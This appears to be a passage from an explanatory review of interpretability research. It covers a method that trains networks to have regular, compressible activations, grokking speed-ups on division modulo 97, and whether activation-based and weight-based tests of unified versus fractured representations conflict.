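The evolved networks came from years of human choices, so they don't offer a practical training method. Sheppard, Albalak and colleagues (2026), in *Are UFOs Real?*, propose one that keeps gradient descent. A unified factored organizer, or UFO, is a second network that compresses the main network's activations and tries to rebuild them. The main network then minimises:

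loss = task error + λ × error in the rebuilt activations

λ sets the weight of the second term. To keep that term low, the main network has to solve its task with activations regular enough for the organizer to compress and rebuild accurately. The organizer learns only from the activations it already rebuilds best. Otherwise it would adapt to the irregular ones, and training would not push the main network to change them.

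On the Picbreeder butterfly, the method could produce much more symmetrical neurons, but results varied with the random starting point, and the butterfly's small body was slightly less accurate. One of the successful networks also had many near-duplicate neurons. A unified code encodes each regularity once, so this network's activations were regular but not unified.

The numerical evidence comes from division modulo 97, a standard task for studying grokking. There are 9,312 problems, and a two-layer transformer trained on half of them. It fitted that half in under 1,000 steps but took about 98,000 to get 99% of the other half right. The table gives the median number of steps to reach that point over eight runs:

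| What the organizer compressed | With weight decay | Without weight decay |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing (no organizer) | 98,000 | 1,255,000 |
| One attention weight, across problems | 8,000 | 11,000 (6 of 8 runs succeeded) |
| A layer's attention weights, for one problem | 13,000 | 16,000 |
| One neuron, across problems | 48,000 (7 of 8 runs succeeded) | No median (1 of 8 runs succeeded) |
| A layer's neurons, for one problem | 31,000 | 66,000 |

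The best results are speed-ups of about 12 times with weight decay and 114 times without it. These figures include only the transformer's steps, not the training of the organizer. An organizer with fixed random weights, applied to a layer's attention weights, still cut the median number of steps from 98,000 to 33,000, so part of the gain doesn't depend on learning what regular activations look like. That part may come just from forcing the activations into fewer dimensions.

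This is strong evidence that pressure towards regular activations can make a network reach a general solution earlier. It doesn't show that the solution is symbol-like, because the circles that networks often learn for modular arithmetic are also regular and compressible, yet they are continuous.

### Do the two lines of work conflict?

*What drives the emergence of symbolic mechanisms* and the Picbreeder studies mostly measure different things. *Towards Error-Centric Intelligence II* (2025) describes fractured representations as ones that match a better representation on ordinary data but respond differently to interventions. Li and Webb intervene on activations, whereas Kumar and colleagues intervene on weights.

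A network could pass the flip test with a badly fractured code. If it stored the rule in five unrelated places, the average difference between ABA and ABB prompts would contain all five copies. The intervention adds that difference in every layer, so the answer would still flip. Conversely, the evolved skull network is close to unified and factored, but the width of the skull's mouth varies continuously and the network has no fillers to move between roles.

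Researchers still disagree about whether diverse data are enough for ordinary training to find a unified code. Shai and colleagues saw an early preference for factoring, which suggests that gradient descent doesn't always entangle things. As a compromise, Sheppard and colleagues propose that language models may have unified codes for topics with plenty of data and fractured ones for topics with little. This would fit the effect of diversity on the flip rate. Kumar and colleagues' main worry would remain, though, because there is always little data on new scientific ideas.

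Applying both tests to the same networks would help. A researcher could change one weight at a time in transformers trained with 50 tokens, both before and after their late switch. If the switch unifies the code, a weight that affects the rule should affect it for only some tokens before the switch and for nearly all of them afterwards.
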